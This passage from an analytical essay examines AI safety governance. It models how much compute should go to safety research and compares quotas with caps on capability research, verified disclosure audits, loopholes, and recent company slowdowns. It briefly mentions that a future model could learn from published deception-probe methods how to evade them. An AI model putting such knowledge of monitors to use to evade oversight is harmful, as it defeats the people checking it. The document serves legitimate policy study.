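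The comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from research is the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 90%. People who disagree strongly about the danger could therefore still agree on where the compute should come from.

### If safety research works badly or speeds up capabilities

Gan also holds the underlying danger fixed and changes how safety research works. In the next table, the company gives safety a constant 14.5% of its compute, all of it taken from customers:

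| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Safety research also advances capabilities | 75% | 59% |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

When safety research is weak, the company is in more danger at full speed and has less to gain from extra compute. If the company learns nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company spends longer in the dangerous stages.

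*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a proposal to cap monthly risk, for example at 1%, while also limiting delay. In its model, the final system without protection would be about 57 times as risky as the cap allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times before the deadline. A regulator can guarantee both the cap and the deadline only if it knows that safety research is productive enough.

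Gan assumes that safety research spills over into capabilities, with a unit of safety compute advancing them a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. This spillover raises the final risk by less than one percentage point. It also brings better models to customers sooner, which leaves room for more safety work within the same limit on lost services. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use that room to cut the risk by about another five percentage points, provided the company spent the gain on safety. The model does not consider that the company might use the extra revenue to expand its capability research, or that rivals might copy its discoveries.

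Jones's model has no spillover, because safety spending in it affects only risk. If that spending also made dangerous AI arrive sooner, the benefits would be smaller than he calculates.

### Companies that race

Gan's main model has one company and a regulator who can enforce the split. The one-year limit on delay stands in for rivals. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), covers competing companies. It cites earlier work showing that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

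In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety advances at a steady rate that neither controls. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies may pause together while they are only a little ahead of safety. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, racing at full speed can also be stable, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

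In that model, faster safety research does not by itself stop a race. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips, which could fund safety research. The tax would also make racing more expensive, but companies with enough to gain from winning would still race.

### One pot of money for three fields

Neither model divides money between controllability, security and interpretability. Jones assigns a single level of effectiveness to all safety spending, and Gan assumes a single stock of safety knowledge that reduces every danger by the same proportion. Gan treats catastrophe mainly as a failure of control, so the theft of model weights enters his model only indirectly, through the lead that the one-year limit represents. He also measures safety research in compute, although much security work depends more on engineers than on compute.

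To divide a budget, an economist would need to estimate how much risk each field addresses and how much of that risk extra spending would remove. Suppose 60% of the remaining risk comes from models that escape control and 40% from stolen weights. If another £1 million would remove 1% of the escape risk or 2% of the theft risk, it would reduce the total by 0.6% if spent on controllability and 0.8% if spent on security, so it should go to security.

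Interpretability research mostly makes other work more effective, so it would enter the model differently. Suppose £1 million of it meant that each later £1 million spent on controllability removed 1.1% of the risk it addresses instead of 1%. Each later £1 million would then remove an extra 0.06% of total risk, and the interpretability research would match the security project's risk reduction after about £13 million more had been spent on controllability. Nobody has measured any of these returns, and better estimates of them would help a funder more than a more detailed model of total spending.

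## Compute quotas for safety research and how they could be checked

The regulator in Gan's model knows how a company divides its compute and can enforce a different split. A real regulator could set a quota, which is a minimum share of compute for safety research, or a cap, which is a maximum share for capability research. It would first have to define safety research, choose a percentage and find a way to check the company's records.

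### Two early targets

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that it was unclear whether the promise meant 20% every year or 20% spread over the four years.

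Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of compute would have shrunk, because the promise covered a fixed amount. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. If compute grows at that rate, 20% of this year's total is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the year after's.

The other target avoids this problem because it is a share of a whole budget. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of papers on AI were about safety. No frontier company has publicly adopted the target. Anthropic's estimate of about 6% covers only compute, but by that measure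 the company would have to increase safety research's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

Neither target included a way for outsiders to check whether it was being met. No published figure showed that OpenAI was failing to keep its promise, and the public learned of the failure from people who had left the company or who spoke to reporters.

### From quotas to caps

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

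The AI Futures Project has made some of the most concrete proposals. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed four options for the US government:

- temporarily stop companies from improving their frontier models, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers
- require minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- let companies use a model for AI research only some time after its training ends, perhaps nine months
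- set a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors

They suggest starting with the simplest option and moving towards the harder ones, but choosing only one of the second and third.

The second option leaves only 5% of compute for everything else, including all capability research. Some chips are always idle or under repair, so the percentages would have to refer to compute in use.

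With limited exceptions, the company would have to publish all the code and results from work done with the 25% of compute reserved for safety. Auditors would then not have to judge whether the compute really went to safety, because a company that secretly used it to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

Requiring publication avoids arguments over definitions, but it suits some safety research badly. If a company published how its deception probes work, a future model could learn from the publication how to evade them. Security research often produces a list of weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed. The exceptions would have to cover much of this work, and auditors would then have to judge its purpose after all. If the research also improved capabilities, publishing it would spread those improvements to every company at once.

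In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on capability research instead. Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after the cap. The figures are illustrations, not data from a company:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
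| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the capability share falls from 66% to 20%. Customers get 32 of the 46 percentage points freed, and misuse classifiers and non-capability research get 7 each.

A cap does not guarantee more safety research, because a company could obey it by giving all 46 points to customers. But under a cap the company gives up less by doing safety research, because it can no longer use that compute to improve its models. In the example, non-capability research rises from about 6% of research compute to about 37%, mostly because capability research falls. That is more than the third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted.

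The company would also need customers for nearly three times as much compute. The cost of the policy depends partly on whether those customers can use that compute, as in Gan's comparison of funding sources.

### Five steps to a verified disclosure

A company that claims to obey a cap or a quota needs a way to prove it. Larsen and Dean describe a procedure for verified compute allocation disclosures, in which an outside auditor checks a company's report of what its compute was used for. It works roughly as follows:

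1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it took, and the code, data or model involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log links to that agent.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capability work or other work.
3. The company weights the hours by the power of the chip, using a common unit such as an hour on an Nvidia H100. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
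4. It discloses the resulting shares to the public, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods and its estimated error rate.
5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

If chip-hours aren't weighted by each chip's computing power, a company could exaggerate the share of compute it gives to safety research by moving that research to old chips. Suppose it has 80 old chips and 20 new ones, each four times as powerful as an old one. If it runs safety research on all the old chips and capability research on the new ones, safety gets 80% of the chip-hours but only half of the compute.

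The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company counted as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be about 45%, but over a year of fortnightly reports a mislabelled project would almost certainly appear. The check still depends on the descriptions being good enough for a reader to recognise that a project is in the wrong category.

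Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Executives who could face legal action for a wrong number would have good reason to check it themselves.

Customers' privacy limits what an auditor can see. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company does not keep their conversations. For these customers, the log would record how much text the model processed but not the text itself, so an auditor could not read the text to check that the work was theirs.

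### What counts as capability research

Classification is the hardest of the five steps. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This category includes experiments with algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running the AI agents that help with either. They admit there are many edge cases.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out requirements for this definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies rename or adjust their work to escape the limit. Experts should also mostly agree on how to apply it, even if they disagree about how useful a given project is.

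Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety and keep serving outside customers, which spreads both power and information about what models can do. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

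They would rather count too much as capability work than too little. A company that wrongly counts a safety project as capability research loses some room under its cap, but if it wrongly counts a capability project as safety research, it can keep speeding up, and other teams will soon describe their projects the same way. They also think the definition can ignore work that takes little compute.

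A cap on compute is sensible for slowing progress, but its effects would differ across the three fields of safety research. Theorists, and engineers who protect model weights, use little compute, so the cap would hardly affect them. Training models to behave well or to supervise other models can take a lot of compute, and it often also makes a model more useful. Under a tight cap, such a project would compete with capability research for compute, and a company might drop the safety project first because it earns less.

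A company with a 20% cap on compute for capability work might have a scalable oversight project that needs 2% of its compute and slightly improves the model's coding. Under the broad definition of capability work, the project would use a tenth of the cap. A regulator could reserve part of the cap for mixed projects that independent reviewers think are mainly useful for safety. That would bring back some of the disputes the broad definition avoids, but only over a small part of the company's compute.

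The same broad definition would make a quota harder to meet. Anthropic already leaves mixed work out of its 6%. A company that had to reach 25% without counting any mixed work might struggle to find enough worthwhile projects, and would be tempted to run bigger experiments than it needed.

### Loopholes and audits

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) has the auditor check both that the compute it can see was used as the company says and that the company has no hidden compute. The second check matters for almost any rule. For example, a company that had promised to wait before using a new model for research could break that promise on chips the auditor didn't know about.

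Companies could also get research done elsewhere, by paying another firm to run experiments or using a rival's public model to write their research code. A cap that moves compute from research to customers makes this easier, because some of those customers may be AI companies. Rules are therefore weaker if they apply to only one company rather than all of them.

If capability projects have to queue for chips and safety projects don't, researchers will find reasons to call their work safety research, even without intending fraud. Larsen and Dean are especially worried about this mislabelling and about the use of outside compute. They recommend requiring companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

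They don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown when a company is trying to cheat, but they argue that with additional measures an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even then. Nobody has tested this on a frontier company. An auditor could start by comparing the logs with the company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, since hidden chips still cost money and need power.

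An error of 6% would matter much less for a cap than for a quota. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capability research might be using 26%, still far below 66%. But a company reporting 4% for safety research might be doing none. Auditors are therefore more likely to be able to enforce a cap on capability research than to confirm a small safety budget. This is a good reason to prefer the cap, even for someone who mainly wants more safety research.

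### How much a cap would slow progress

Cutting capability compute by 70% would not make progress 70% slower, because researchers would cancel their least promising experiments first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the rate at which a company improves its software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

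With labour unchanged, a 1% increase in research compute speeds up progress by about 0.45%. Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of compute would therefore slow progress to about 58% of its former rate, since (20 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58. The square-root rule that fits Parrack's numbers gives 55%.

But labour would not stay the same if AI agents did some of it. Agents run on the same chips as the experiments, and their work counts towards the cap. Suppose AI does half of the research labour, and the company cuts its agents' compute in the same proportion as everything else. Total labour would fall to about 65% of its former level, and progress to 46%:

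| Capability share of compute | Progress if people do all the labour | If AI does half | If AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 58% | 46% | 30% |
| 15% | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 5% | 31% | 22% | 8% |

The 5% row matches the August proposal if all the compute outside its two minimum shares went to capability research. The last column falls in proportion to compute because the two exponents add up to 1. A cap therefore has a larger effect as AI takes over research.

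In practice, a company could reduce the fall by moving chips from agents to experiments, or the reverse. But the formula covers only improvements in software, and the cap also applies to training runs, so new models would get less training compute.

A percentage cap also allows more compute for capability research as the company grows. You reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its spending, a company in its position that cut capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute would return to its original amount of capability compute in about ten months.

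The cap would still keep the company permanently about ten months behind where it would otherwise have been. Larsen and Dean favour a 15% cap from January 2027, which by the same calculation would put the company about 13 months behind, close to their own rough estimate of a year's delay. A limit on the total amount of capability compute, rather than its share, would slow progress more each year.

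### What is driving the acceleration

A cap on compute makes sense only if compute is an important cause of fast progress. The best evidence on this is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team's main estimate was that the speed of progress had doubled. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

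The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic may also have redacted evidence that would strengthen the case.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more training compute, so software alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, doing this through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra thinks the gain in researchers' output may now be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

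If researchers get ten times as much done with AI as without it, about 90% of their output depends on AI. If that help shrank in proportion to compute, a 20% cap would reduce software progress to about 34% of its former rate.

Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves 80% of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that compute doubles too. If labour and compute had grown together, labour would deserve 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit.

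The argument assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute at a reasonable price. It also depends partly on what "credit" means. If Anthropic gave researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, AI was still the original cause. Tadepalli's calculation is therefore more useful for judging which limits would work than for explaining what started the acceleration.

A cap on capability compute would work under either explanation, because agents and experiments both use the capped compute. Which explanation is right matters more for the third option of August, which would make companies wait about nine months before using a model for AI research. That rule would reduce the quality of AI labour but would not limit experiments. If Tadepalli is right, it would slow progress less than METR's estimate suggests.

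### What companies have done

The Hugging Face breach and the results of internal tests on 7 August triggered OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026. Astra, then unreleased, did so well in the tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It continued smaller runs to test its safeguards.

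Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. Some online commenters suspected that a pause for safety could be a cover story for a training run that had gone badly, and asked how outsiders could tell. OpenAI promised a technical report, but a compute disclosure could have answered part of the question directly by showing how much less compute went to reinforcement learning during those two weeks and where the freed compute went.

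Amodei's proposals rely on people inside companies for this kind of checking. In the September essay, Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. The essay defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, not as stopping training. Its main reason for pacing now, besides the danger of a destructive swarm of agents, is that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

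*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of progress, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of these ideas, including leaving states free to pass stricter laws, but argues that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging other companies to match them does not justify the extra competition Anthropic creates. The disagreement is partly about how safe careful engineering can make AI, which a rule on compute cannot settle.

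Anthropic has also acted alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland and colleagues had suggested waiting about nine months.

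The six-week delay will probably achieve very little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is probably because researchers and agents keep finding improvements through smaller-scale research while the training run is delayed, and the run can include them all when it starts.

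Lifland calls this build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang". It can lead to a sudden jump when training resumes, and in the meantime someone could steal the improvements. OpenAI's pause has the same weakness if its researchers continued their other experiments. A cap on all capability compute would prevent more of the build-up because it also covers those experiments. But a company would give up more under such a cap and have more reason to worry about rivals that had no cap.

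The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. Fixing a known weakness in its security before a powerful model exists could matter more than two or three days of extra time. The delay also gives other companies an example to follow, although outsiders can't yet check how much of Anthropic's compute moved to security and alignment.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting what models can do instead of how much compute goes into research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal and responds with Anthropic's data. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. No company would exceed a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

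A loss limit has an advantage over a compute cap, because a company that finds a more efficient algorithm would reach the limit sooner instead of escaping it. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could still use that stage to make its model more capable. Kaplan says a complete system would have to correct for the measure's drawbacks. Adding a cap on all capability compute, including reinforcement learning, would close much of this gap.
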